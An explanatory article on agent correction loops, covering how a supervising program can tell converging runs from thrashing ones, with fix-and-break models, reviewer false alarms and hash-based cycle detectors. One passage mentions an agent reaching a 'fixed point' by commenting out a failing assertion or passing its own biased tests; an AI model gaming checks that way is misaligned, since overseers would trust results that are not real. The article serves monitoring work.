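# Converging or thrashing: how a supervising loop can tell whether an AI agent is making progress, and when it should stop and ask a human

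## Agent correction loops, and what converging and thrashing mean

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output until the model reports that the task is done. Many systems now check the work at that point. If the check finds a fault, the system sends the agent a correction, and the agent tries again before any person has looked at the work. This cycle is a correction loop, and one pass through work, check and correction is a round.

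Many such loops reach an acceptable result within a few rounds. Others take far longer but still get there, and some undo and redo the same change until someone stops them. Whoever runs a loop wants to let the slow ones continue and stop the futile ones, but this is hard because the two can produce much the same record for long stretches.

### The parts of a loop

Suppose a small online shop has an agent edit the code of its product page. A check then evaluates the result. Here the check is a script that times how long the page takes to load and compares its prices with those in the shop's database. In other loops it may be a test suite, a linter (a program that flags suspect code by fixed rules), a second language model that reviews the work, or a person. Each specific fault that a check reports, such as "page too slow", is a finding. The correction is the message that returns the findings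 to the agent, with or without advice on how to fix them.

A supervisor is the program or model that watches the rounds and decides whether to continue, correct, change approach or stop. When it sends corrections to a working agent without involving a person, this is called automated steering. Escalation means pausing the loop and asking a human to make a decision, and doesn't include switching to a stronger model. The stopping rule determines when the loop ends, for example when no findings are open or when the loop reaches a hard limit on rounds, time or money.

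Commercial tools already work much like the shop example. Anthropic's guide *Loop engineering* defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". In one example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has to raise a homepage's score on Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, to 90 or above, and must stop after five tries. Each time the agent tries to finish, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the score is too low.

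*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) adds two parts to the list, a trigger that starts the loop and a memory that keeps progress and decisions on disk between rounds. Macedo also wants every loop to end in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted), so that running out of money is never mistaken for success. "Stalled" is the hard state to apply, because somebody has to be able to recognise it.

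### Loop engineering in 2026

The idea is older than its current name. TechTalks' *Demystifying loop engineering* (2026) traces it from ReAct, a 2022 method that let models alternate between reasoning and using tools, through the open-source AutoGPT experiments of 2023, to the "Ralph loop" of 2025. The Ralph loop is a one-line shell script that replays the same prompt with a fresh context each time, while all the state stays in files.

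The practice quickly gained a following in June 2026. In an interview that Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* dates to 2 June, Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, described writing loops as the stage after steering several agent sessions by hand. Five days later Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent program OpenClaw, posted that developers should stop prompting coding agents and design loops that prompt them. The same day, Osmani (2026) defined the practice in *Loop Engineering* as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent", though he called himself sceptical and warned about the cost. Loops are attractive because a developer who runs several agents spends much of the day on the same small handoffs, such as checking whether the automated tests passed and pasting the failures back in, and a script can do that.

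Macedo read and classified fifty loops from a public catalogue. The main check was a deterministic test or a fixed rule in 70% of them, a model acting as judge in 22%, and a person in only one loop. Yet a person still started 78% of the loops by hand. The catalogue is not a random sample, but it suggests that people have stepped back from checking the work more than from starting the loops.

### The loop as an equation

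Let x(t) stand for the work as it is in round t (for the shop, all the files behind the page) and c(t) for the correction that follows from checking it. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), c(t)),

where F covers everything the agent does with the old version and the correction to produce a new version. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, use a simpler form, C(n+1) = f(C(n)), because in their experiments one model both looked for the bugs and fixed them. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes a(t+1) = F(a(t)) for the same reason. Keeping c apart is worthwhile for a supervisor, since c is the term it can most readily change.

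The equation is better for naming outcomes than for predicting them. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same x and c can lead to different next versions. An agent that remembers earlier rounds also has information that isn't in x. Tacheny also points out that the classical stability theorems assume conditions that nobody can verify for a language model rewriting text.

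A fixed point is a version of the work that the loop would leave unchanged because no check returns a correction. In symbols, it is an x* for which F(x*, c*) = x* when the correction c* is empty. The correction must be empty because a file can also stay the same when the loop is stuck. In the experiments of Wang-Lin and colleagues, this happened when the model replaced some lines with identical ones, or tried to replace text that the file did not contain, while still claiming that there was a bug.

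Converging means moving towards a fixed point, whether quickly or slowly. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) found this pattern when they had a language model repeatedly improve the readability of the same code. The model restructured the code heavily in the early rounds, then changed it less and less. When progress is slow, the gains are small or far apart, separated by plateaus, which are stretches of rounds with no measurable gain. During a plateau, a supervising loop can't tell from the count of open findings whether progress has paused or ended.

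An agent is thrashing when it keeps changing its work without getting closer to acceptance, typically by undoing and redoing the same changes. The term comes from operating systems. *Thrashing* (Denning, 1968) used it for the near-total collapse in performance that occurs when a computer runs too many programs in too little memory and spends its time moving pages of data in and out of storage instead of computing.

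A single reversal does not amount to thrashing, because loops sometimes break something and fix it on the way to a better version. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) tracked language models from late 2024 as they repaired configuration files for cloud servers over up to five rounds. In 28.5% of 5,968 runs, at least one security check went from passing to failing and back, or the reverse. Repairs broke a passing check 2,639 times, but in 36.6% of those cases the check passed again later in the run. Four-fifths of these recoveries came in the next round. (One check can cover several servers or accounts, which inflates the count of breakages; under a stricter count, 44.0% recovered.)

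### Exact cycles, near-repeats and aimless change

In an exact cycle, the work returns to an identical earlier version after p rounds, where p is greater than one. If x(t) is the work at round t, then x(t+p) = x(t). Wang-Lin and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, changed the length l − k + 1 in a line of C++ to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Its explanations contradicted its edits: it called l − k + 1 the right length while removing it, then found fault with it while restoring it. The model saw only the current file, with no tests or record of earlier rounds, and the experimenters had turned off random sampling, so the same file always led to the same edit and the cycle could not end. Some cycles in the experiment alternated between a program that passed the hidden tests and one that failed them, so the model replaced a correct program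 every other round. Larger agents with tests and a memory have more ways to escape a cycle, and the experiment does not show how often they get stuck in one.

Near-repeats are versions that differ in wording or detail but amount to the same thing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for fifteen rounds. The outputs fell into two alternating groups. In one example, about the filibuster in the US Senate, the versions from rounds seven and nine differ by a single word, "simple", while the round-eight version is phrased differently throughout. The paper also measures how similar each version is to the one two rounds earlier, where 1 means identical text, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83. A test for exact equality would have missed most of these repeats. Near-repeats can also occur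 in code. Peitek and colleagues saw a model switch back and forth within a small set of very similar variable names.

Aimless change has no such pattern. Each version is new, but none is closer to acceptance. Tacheny calls this regime "exploratory", and distinguishes it from a "contractive" regime that settles and an "oscillatory" one that cycles. In his experiments, text settled when a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and wandered when the same model repeatedly negated it. He defined the oscillatory regime, but none of his prompts produced it. For coding agents, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) distinguishes repeated edits to one fragment from "blind strategy switching", in which the tool abandons its approach after a failure and tries something unrelated. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports such loops in test repair. Three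 of ten families of test scenarios never converged during the observation period, and the worst produced 113 failure reports in a row without a single test that would run.

All of these are thrashing if they continue without gain. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) define "Confused Thrashing" as trying at least three edits on the right file, none of which is left in the final version. They examined 914 failures in which a coding agent had found the right place to edit, and 266 of them (29.1%) fitted this definition. A supervisor can't apply it during a run because it requires the finished run and a known correct answer.

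### A fixed point can still be wrong

A loop that has settled has satisfied its checks, but whether the work is good depends on those checks. Wang-Lin and colleagues found many runs that settled on incorrect programs, and in one experiment they caused this deliberately. They located an internal signal that accompanies the verdict "buggy" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, and weakened it. The model then stopped editing altogether, so every program, correct or incorrect, stayed as it was and counted as finished by the loop's own standard.

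Checks used in practice also fail, in less artificial ways. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) discusses FlowGen, a system in which a language model writes both the code and the tests, and which stops once the code passes. Such a system can converge on code that passes its own biased tests but fails other people's. An agent may also reach a fixed point by changing the check, for example by commenting out a failing assertion. *The Coming Loop*, a programmer's blog post of June 2026, describes a milder failure, in which each round adds another small defence against errors and the code looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. The post reports good results from loops for porting code between languages and for performance experiments, but not for code that has to last.

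### Three runs of the shop page

Suppose the shop's agent has done the job three times, and each time the check found six faults in the first round. These are invented counts of the open findings per round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| Slow run | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Thrashing run | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

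The fast run reaches a fixed point in round 4. The slow run plateaus at times and has cleared only three findings by round 8, but none of those findings has come back.

In the thrashing run, each round from round 4 onwards has one open finding, but not always the same one. In round 4 it is "page too slow". The agent adds a cache, a stored copy of the page that the server can send without rebuilding it. The page is now fast, but the copy shows yesterday's prices, so the finding in round 5 is "prices out of date". The agent removes the cache, and in round 6 the page is too slow again. A finding that was resolved in an earlier round and is open again is called a returned finding. The findings in rounds 6, 7 and 8 are all returned findings. If the agent restores the old files exactly each time, this is an exact cycle with p = 2. If it writes the cache a little differently each time, the versions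 are near-repeats.

The thrashing run looks closer to finishing than the slow one if you only count open findings. At round 8 the thrashing run has one and the slow run has three, and the thrashing run has had fewer since round 2. It did make progress early on, with five of the six faults gone by round 4.

Waiting for the count to stop falling does not help either. Macedo's sample specification for a loop that writes software tests ends the loop with "no progress" after two rounds in a row without improvement. Its patience window, the number of consecutive rounds a signal must persist before the supervisor acts on it, is two. In the shop example, this rule stops both the slow run and the thrashing run in the sixth round. With one more round, the slow run would have cleared another finding, and the thrashing run would have put the cache back.

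## Why repeated corrections can fail to settle

The shop's agent could go on adding and removing its cache forever. Some repeated procedures can't cycle like this. If you repeatedly halve a number and add 3, the results approach 6 whatever number you start with. Starting from 0 gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and starting from 100 gives 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on. Correction loops aren't guaranteed to settle, and at least five things can prevent it: conflicting requirements, a goal the agent can't reach, a reviewer that objects to good work, lost context, and corrections that add no information.

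### When repetition must converge

Mathematicians call the property that makes the number example safe contraction. Write F(x) for the version that follows x, leaving the correction out for the moment, and d for a distance between versions. F is a contraction if there is a fixed number k below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y)

for every pair of versions x and y. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that repeating such a rule leads from any start to one and the same fixed point, provided the space has no gap where that point ought to be. The core of the argument is short. Applied to two successive versions, the condition makes each step at most k times as long as the one before, so the steps dwindle to nothing. It also rules out the cache problem. If F turned version A into B and B back into A, the outputs would be exactly as far apart as the inputs, and k could not be below 1.

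Text fits this condition badly. The most obvious distance between two files is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other. If two files are one edit apart, a contraction has to make their next versions less than one edit apart. Since this distance is always a whole number, it would have to be 0, so both files would lead to the same next version. Any file can be turned into any other through single-character edits, so an agent that met the condition would have to produce the same next version from every file, which no useful agent does.

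Distances based on meaning are less brittle. Software can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a rule might well shrink the distances between embeddings. But relying on this requires a k below 1 that holds for every pair of texts, and a language model has no formula from which to derive one. Tacheny therefore treats the model as a black box and only describes what his loops did. Random sampling is another obstacle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many loops settle without meeting it.

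### Models that rewrite their own text

Tacheny ran two loops for 50 rounds each on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. He compared embeddings on a similarity scale he had calibrated against human judgements. The first loop's prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. Similarity between successive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. The second loop's prompt asked for a one-sentence summary followed by a complete negation of its main idea. Similarity between successive versions was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

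Whether the first loop "settled" depends partly on the radius used to group its versions into clusters. A large radius puts the whole run in one cluster, a medium radius gives two, with the shift around round 20, and a small radius gives five. Even in the second medium-radius cluster, which spans rounds 21 to 50, nine of the thirty versions were outliers. Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, determines whether a loop settles, but one reported run per prompt, on one sentence, is weak evidence for such a general claim.

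Wang and colleagues used far more material in their paraphrase experiment than Tacheny did, with 1,000 English sentences and eight models, and they found the period-two cycles that he didn't. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86 on their measure of similarity to the version two rounds earlier, based on edit distance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Tacheny measured meaning and Wang and colleagues measured wording. A sentence that alternated between two phrasings with the same meaning could count as settled in his experiment and as cycling in theirs.

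The paper's explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model readily produces it again. As the rounds went on, each version became easier to predict from the one before, and the earlier version became about as easy to predict from the later one. The cycle persisted when the experimenters picked one of four prompts at random each round, alternated between four models, or raised the sampling randomness. Randomly swapping words in 5% of the text lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73. Other reversible tasks gave similar results, including polishing a text (0.86) and translating it back and forth (0.87).

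Some of this comes from the set-up. The experimenters sampled ten candidates each round and kept the most likely one. When they chose at random instead, the cycle weakened. Paraphrasing also requires changing the text, so no version could be a fixed point. The nearest equivalent in a correction loop is a reviewer that always asks for one more improvement.

### The fix-and-break model

Even when nobody can say whether a particular piece of work will settle, it is possible to work out what happens on average. Suppose a model answers many questions and then goes over all its answers again, round after round. A right answer stays right with chance r, and the model repairs a wrong one with chance s. If a(t) is the share of right answers after round t, then

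a(t+1) = r · a(t) + s · (1 − a(t)).

The share stops moving when a(t+1) equals a(t). Solving for that value gives

a* = s / (1 − r + s).

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation gives a(t+1) − a* = (r − s)(a(t) − a*), so the gap to a* shrinks by a factor of r − s each round. The average therefore converges to a* even if no individual answer ever settles.

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.3, the limit is 75% and the factor is 0.6. A model that starts with half its answers right goes to 60%, 66%, 69.6% and so on. Once it reaches 75%, each round still breaks a tenth of the right answers, which is 7.5% of the total, and repairs three tenths of the wrong ones, also 7.5%. So 15% of all answers flip every round while the average stays at 75%. The average also doesn't show whether the same few answers keep flipping or different ones flip each round.

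The model comes from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They call r and s Confidence Level and Critique Score, names taken from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured both rates in one round of self-correction and used them to predict the accuracy curve, which closely matched five actual rounds on a selection of eight models and eight datasets. Llama 3 8B ended at the same accuracy whether it started with all answers wrong or all answers right. With the prompt "Are you sure?", its limit was below its starting accuracy, so further rounds made its answers worse. All these experiments used older models that corrected themselves without outside feedback, so they don't show that r and s stay constant when a test suite reports new faults every round.

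A loop usually works on one thing with several requirements, all of which must hold at once. If the six requirements on the shop's page behaved like six such answers, independently of one another, all six would hold in about 18% of rounds (0.75 to the sixth power). In this example, reducing breakage helps more than speeding up repairs. Tripling the repair rate from 30% to 90% would raise the share of rounds in which all six hold to 53%, while leaving the repair rate at 30% and cutting the breakage rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 82%.

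Correction also becomes less likely to help as the work improves, because there are more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair. If a is the share of answers that are right, r the share of right answers a round leaves right, and s the share of wrong answers it repairs, the round raises the average only if s is greater than (1 − r) · a/(1 − a). In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) points out that the multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 when 75% of the answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a round that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers the average even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Reitich also reanalysed published results for GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems, where correct answers fell from 191 to 183 after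 one round of self-correction without feedback. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

### Requirements that conflict

The check on the shop's page reports only what is failing now, so the corrections alternate between speed and prices. Each correction makes sense on its own but undoes the one before. Here r and s in the fix-and-break model are no longer separate rates, because repairing one requirement breaks the other. An agent that carried out each correction more faithfully would cycle more reliably.

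Some requirements that seem to conflict can both be met. The server could cache the page without its prices and fetch those separately. The loop doesn't reach this solution because neither correction includes the other requirement. The recoveries that Agyekum and Santos recorded suggest that agents often do resolve such conflicts.

Other conflicts are real. Suppose the shop requires the complete page, including prices, to load within 0.2 seconds, and every price to come from a fresh database query. If the query alone takes half a second and nobody is allowed to change the database, the agent cannot meet both requirements.

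### Goals the agent can't reach

A single requirement can also be impossible to meet. In Anthropic's example, the agent couldn't reach the Lighthouse score of 90 if the page were slow because of an outside supplier's script that the agent had no permission to change. It would still respond to each correction with a new version, and it would get the same finding every time.

Sometimes no version can meet every requirement, as with the shop that has the slow database. This is easy to confuse with a case where an acceptable version exists but the agent can't produce it from its present position, given its tools, its permissions and the corrections it receives. That is what happens at the shop whose agent never tries caching the page without its prices.

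Repeated failure can look the same in both cases. It doesn't even prove that success is out of reach, because an agent with a 10% chance of success in each round will still fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. Evidence from outside the loop is more useful. Timing the database query shows that A is empty, and one working page built by a person shows that it isn't. The two cases need different remedies. When A is empty, somebody has to change the requirements, which a supervisor usually has no authority to do. When R is too small, another tool, another model or a better correction may be enough.

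R depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the agent's permissions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on correcting their own errors over up to three rounds. A DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and almost none afterwards, while GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had corrected 68% by the third. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which a model can catch by checking its work, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of the rest were errors in setting up the problem or in logic, which the model could fix only by starting again from a different idea. Three models are too few to establish the hypothesis, but if it is right, a more capable agent may get stuck less often, and repeated attempts may be less likely to help when it does.

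The check also limits which errors a loop can find. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a system in which a verifier screens a model's answers and can detect only some of the errors. Each round removes a fraction c of the detectable errors d, so d(t+1) = (1 − c) · d(t), which shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the undetectable errors don't change. The loop then settles on a version outside A, although its record looks like success. The model assumes that the verifier's blind spots never change, which the paper describes as its least realistic assumption.

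### Reviewers that object to good work

Suppose five reviewers judge a faultless version, and each wrongly objects 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five approve is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the loop sends a good version back for repair about two times out of three. If the same version were reviewed repeatedly without changes, it would take about three rounds on average to pass. But the agent edits it to meet each objection, and every edit could break something.

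This calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is a weak assumption because five copies of the same model will often make the same mistake. If all five always objected to the same versions, 80% of good versions would pass and the other 20% never would, however often the agent resubmitted them. A reviewer whose verdict varies therefore delays the loop, while one that finds the same non-existent fault every time prevents it from finishing.

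*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often models reject correct code. Five models judged whether solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks met their descriptions, without running the code. Each task had a correct and a faulty solution. With a plain yes-or-no question on HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the rate rose to 73.2% for GPT-4o and 36.0% for Claude. A correction loop needs the explanation and often uses the fix, so its prompt will tend to be the kind that led models to reject more correct code.

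With the longer, stricter prompt, GPT-4o accepted no faulty HumanEval solutions, down from four with the plain question, but its wrong rejections rose from 43 to 120. Across all models and tasks, nearly half of the wrong rejections that came with a reason claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, and an agent can't satisfy a reviewer that makes up a new requirement each time.

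These functions are short, and the models are no longer the newest. A reviewer that can run tests can also use them to catch its own false alarms. The percentages come from one verdict per program, so they don't show how much of the error is random, which another round might correct, and how much is a fixed bias.

Some designs require unanimity in spite of this. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a loop in which a main agent writes a plan or code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic examines the review. The reviewer and critic exchange text until they agree, while the work stays unchanged. The main agent then edits the work, and a new review begins from scratch. The loop ends only when the reviewer finds no flaw in the work on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately. If they need any discussion, the work goes through another round, even if they end up approving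 it.

Qiu and Gill say that freezing the work keeps the main agent from editing on one reviewer's opinion before anyone has tested that opinion. They also found single reviewers erratic, tending to approve without checking or to list trivial complaints and miss the real fault. They justify the first-pass rule by arguing that if the reviewer had to think twice or the critic had to push back, the work has not reached the point where both "obviously approve it without discussion". This is a sound way to keep bad work out. If five reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of missing a given fault, all five would miss it only about 0.2% of the time.

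The protocol often sends good work back for changes. If two judges each independently object to good work 20% of the time, a good version passes both only 64% of the time. Because the protocol reviews the plan and then the code, a good plan and good code both pass at the first attempt only 41% of the time. Even when the critic persuades the reviewer to drop a false alarm, leaving a review that lists no flaws, the instructions still send the main agent back to edit the work in response.

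The general instructions set no limit on these outer rounds. Qiu and Gill allowed two per phase in their trial on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With that limit, the design solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). So strict review can improve results when a limit ends the loop. The trial doesn't show how long the loop would run without one.

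In one of their cases, a false alarm led to a failed patch. The task was to add one option to a file writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without review, the agent did this in a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The issue had not mentioned this, but the critic did not reject the question. The main agent then built the extra function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed.

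### Lost context

A language model works only with the text in its limited context window. In a long run, the early rounds drop out of the window or survive only as a summary. The agent then finds a cache with no explanation of why it was added, and removing it looks like a tidy way to get fresh prices. A loop that starts every round with a fresh context, as the Ralph loop does, runs the same risk unless an earlier round wrote the reason to a file.

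Qiu and Gill note that current models still forget or ignore instructions, especially as the context window fills. Their reviewers and critics start without memory, so their protocol gives each one the full material every time, including the project's documents and the current exchange of reviews. The protocol doesn't list exchanges from earlier outer rounds among that material, so a new reviewer could raise an objection that a previous pair had already settled.

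Showing a model a little more of its earlier output may only lengthen the cycle. When Wang and colleagues showed the model both the current and previous versions and asked for something different from either, the paraphrases went into a cycle of three. Each new version avoided the two the model was shown and returned to the one before them.

Adding more text to the prompt can also make revisions worse. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material that another model had produced to help, it broke 100. The share of programs that still worked, which is r in the fix-and-break model, fell from 92% to 72%, although the programs, model and instructions were the same. The experiment included only working programs, so it can't show whether the extra material would have helped to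 repair broken ones. But it is a reason to pass on the decisions from earlier rounds, such as why the cache is there, rather than everything written in those rounds.

### Corrections that carry no new information

A correction like "Still failing, try again" gives the agent no new information. If the work and the correction are the same as before, and the agent has no memory of its last attempt, its next version is another random sample from the same distribution. If random sampling is off, the agent produces the same version again.

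In much of the research on self-correction, the model reviews its own answer without outside evidence. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, and that larger models and better prompts helped only in the first attempt or two. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which tested two small Qwen3 models on six benchmarks, most of the gain also came from the first correction. Rounds after the first brought no gain when a new answer had to score higher than the old one to replace it. When every new answer replaced the old one, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving through the third round, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at the second.

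Qiu and Gill found that even the first correction brought no gain on 105 programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of them both without review and after criticising and revising its own code. They attribute this to the same model writing and reviewing the code, and making the same mistakes in both roles.

A small amount of information can be enough to change this. In the GPT-4 results that Reitich reanalysed, self-correction without feedback reduced the number of correct answers by eight. A second procedure added only the knowledge of which answers were wrong, using the answer key to send back just those. It fixed four of the nine errors, raising the number of correct answers from 191 to 195.

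So even an uninformative correction can be useful. If the check recognises every good version and the loop stops there, then r is 1 and further attempts can only help. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt will succeed within five attempts 83% of the time, even if every correction is just "try again". If the check is unreliable, the loop may miss a good version and carry on. And if the agent has no chance of fixing the remaining fault, more attempts won't help.

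## Detecting a return to an earlier state

A supervisor can catch the shop's agent adding and removing a cache, without understanding caches, by checking whether the loop has returned to an earlier state. A short script can do this without calling a language model, and several agent programs already include one.

### Fingerprints and periods

In each round, the script records something such as the agent's last command or the files it has edited, and normalises the record by removing details that vary without meaning anything. For example, vtcode-core, a library behind a coding agent, treats an empty path, "." and "./" as the same folder. It also merges the different names a model can use for the same file-reading setting, so that the detector still recognises a repeated call if the model switches names.

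The script then hashes the record. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and two different texts almost never share one. The string serves as a fingerprint, so the script can store a few dozen characters per round instead of every file. It keeps the latest fingerprints in a list, called the window, and looks for a pattern that repeats every p rounds:

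```
recent = []                            # newest last
after each round:
    recent.append(hash(normalise(record)))
    recent = recent[-12:]              # keep the last 12
    for p in 1, 2, 3, 4:
        tail = recent[-3*p:]           # room for three full turns
        if len(tail) == 3*p and tail[p:] == tail[:-p]:
            report("cycle of length", p)
            break
```

The last test compares the recent fingerprints with a copy of the same sequence shifted by p places. A-A-A matches with p = 1, A-B-A-B-A-B with p = 2, and A-B-C-A-B-C-A-B-C with p = 3. A window of 12 fingerprints holds three repetitions of a cycle up to four rounds long, and the script misses longer cycles.

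Three full turns is a choice, and other detectors settle for less. *Building a Browser Agent That Doesn't Get Stuck*, a blog post partly drafted by a language model, hashes the web page that the agent sees. If h(t) is the hash at step t, its rule for an alternating pattern is

h(t) = h(t−2) = h(t−4) and h(t−1) = h(t−3),

which is two and a half turns. In the shop's thrashing run, the same two findings alternate from round 4 onwards. A script that fingerprints the findings and asks for two full turns reports the cycle in round 7. The browser agent's rule reports it in round 8, and the three-turn version in round 9.

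### What a single repeat proves

Linters had this problem before language models did, because one automatic fix can undo another. ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …*, a help page for the standard JavaScript linter, gives the example of a configuration with two conflicting rules, one that removes a trailing comma and another that puts it back on the next pass. ESLint has warned about such cycles since version 9.23.0. Before that, according to the announcement that Frontend Feeds (2025) reproduced, the only sign was that the "fixed" code still contained fixable errors, which puzzled many users.

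In the copy of ESLint's code that Chromium hosts, the linter compares the text after each pass with the text from two passes earlier and stops if they are identical. This catches cycles of length two, but a longer cycle continues until ESLint reaches its limit of ten passes.

RuboCop, a Ruby linter, stores a checksum (a kind of hash) of every version of the file and compares each new checksum with all the earlier ones, so it can find a cycle of any length. It also lists the rules that made the corrections at each stage of the cycle. One RuboCop error message shows rules about line length, alignment and empty methods in a cycle of four passes, which ESLint's comparison would have missed.

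According to a comment in RuboCop's code, if a file matches an earlier version of itself even once, "we definitely have an infinite loop". This is correct for a linter. Let S(t) be the whole state of a system at step t, meaning everything that affects what happens next. If the system is deterministic, then S(t+1) = G(S(t)) for some fixed rule G. If S(t+p) = S(t), applying G to both sides gives S(t+p+1) = S(t+1), and so on, so the system repeats the same p steps forever. A linter's rules don't change during a run, and it carries nothing from one pass to the next that affects its fixes, so the text of the file is the whole state.

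An agent usually meets neither condition, because its output is randomly sampled and it remembers earlier rounds. When the shop's agent removes its cache for the second time, the files may be identical to an earlier version, but the context window now contains a record of the first attempt, which could lead the agent to try something different. The outside world may also have changed. For example, somebody may have sped up the database. The Ralph loop is closer to a linter because it uses fresh contexts, but random sampling can still break the cycle.

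In *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the model in rare cases called the same tool with the same parameters endlessly. The user had set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixed the random seed. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, on the same forum, another user reported calls that looped for hours, in some cases 37, although the same prompt finished within seconds when run again a few minutes later. If that report is accurate, the prompt did not make the loop inevitable.

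One repeat is weak evidence that an agent is stuck, especially since Agyekum and Santos found that many repairs that break a check are corrected in the next round. Several repeats are stronger evidence but not proof. If an agent has an even chance of breaking out each time it returns to a state, it will still return three times in a row 12.5% of the time.

A run can also be endless without repeating a state. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one, but a file can keep growing, so RuboCop also stops after 200 passes. *Infinite loop bug in rubocop 1.57.0* (ydakuka, 2023) is a user's report of a crash on a single file after RuboCop had made 398 corrections. The error trace points to the 200-pass limit rather than the checksum test, so two layout rules had apparently kept changing the file for 200 passes without producing the same version twice.

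### What to compare

The script works the same way whatever it fingerprints, but what it fingerprints determines what it can find. Actions are the easiest to record. They reveal an agent that keeps trying to read a file that doesn't exist, the kind of behaviour that led the developers of the coding agent OpenDev to add a detector. But repeated actions are also normal in a correction loop, where an agent should run the same test command after every edit to the code.

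Recording the result along with the action removes many of these false alarms. An agent that runs the tests three times and gets three different lists of failures is not in a loop. Results also contain timestamps, process numbers and other values that never repeat, so the comparison should ignore them. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes how the program compares a command's status, exit code and output, and ignores how long it took and which folder it ran in.

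Hashing the files catches an agent that restores an earlier version exactly, but little else. In the shop's thrashing run, the agent could leave a comment behind or rename a variable when it removes the cache in round 5. The code and its hash in round 6 would then differ from those in round 4, even though the page is too slow again for the same reason. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so hashes can't show that two versions are nearly the same.

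The supervisor can detect this return by fingerprinting the open findings, such as failing tests. It sorts their names, joins them into one text and hashes it. Rounds 4, 6 and 8 then have the same fingerprint, even if the agent wrote the code differently each time. Different states can also share a fingerprint. For example, two quite different designs can both be too slow, so matching findings are weaker evidence of a return than matching files.

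Normalising can also remove the evidence of progress. Suppose the check reports "page loads in 3.1 seconds". The supervisor has to drop the number, or no two fingerprints will match. But if the next rounds bring 2.6 and then 2.2 seconds, the number is the only sign that the agent is making progress.

An unchanged list of findings shows only a plateau, whereas repeating the same action with the same result suggests that an agent is stuck. The slow run has four open findings in rounds 4, 5 and 6. If they are the same four, the script reports a cycle of length one in round 6, even though the agent fixes another fault in round 7. A supervisor that fingerprints findings should therefore ignore stretches in which the list does not change, and look for findings that went away and came back. It can follow each finding separately, because one unrelated fault in the list changes the combined hash.

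### Thresholds in existing detectors

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a stuck detector that is on by default and checks for five patterns. The first two are the same action producing the same result four times and the same action ending in an error three times. The third is three or more agent messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress. The fourth is alternation between two steps, and the fifth is a run of errors caused by an overfull context window.

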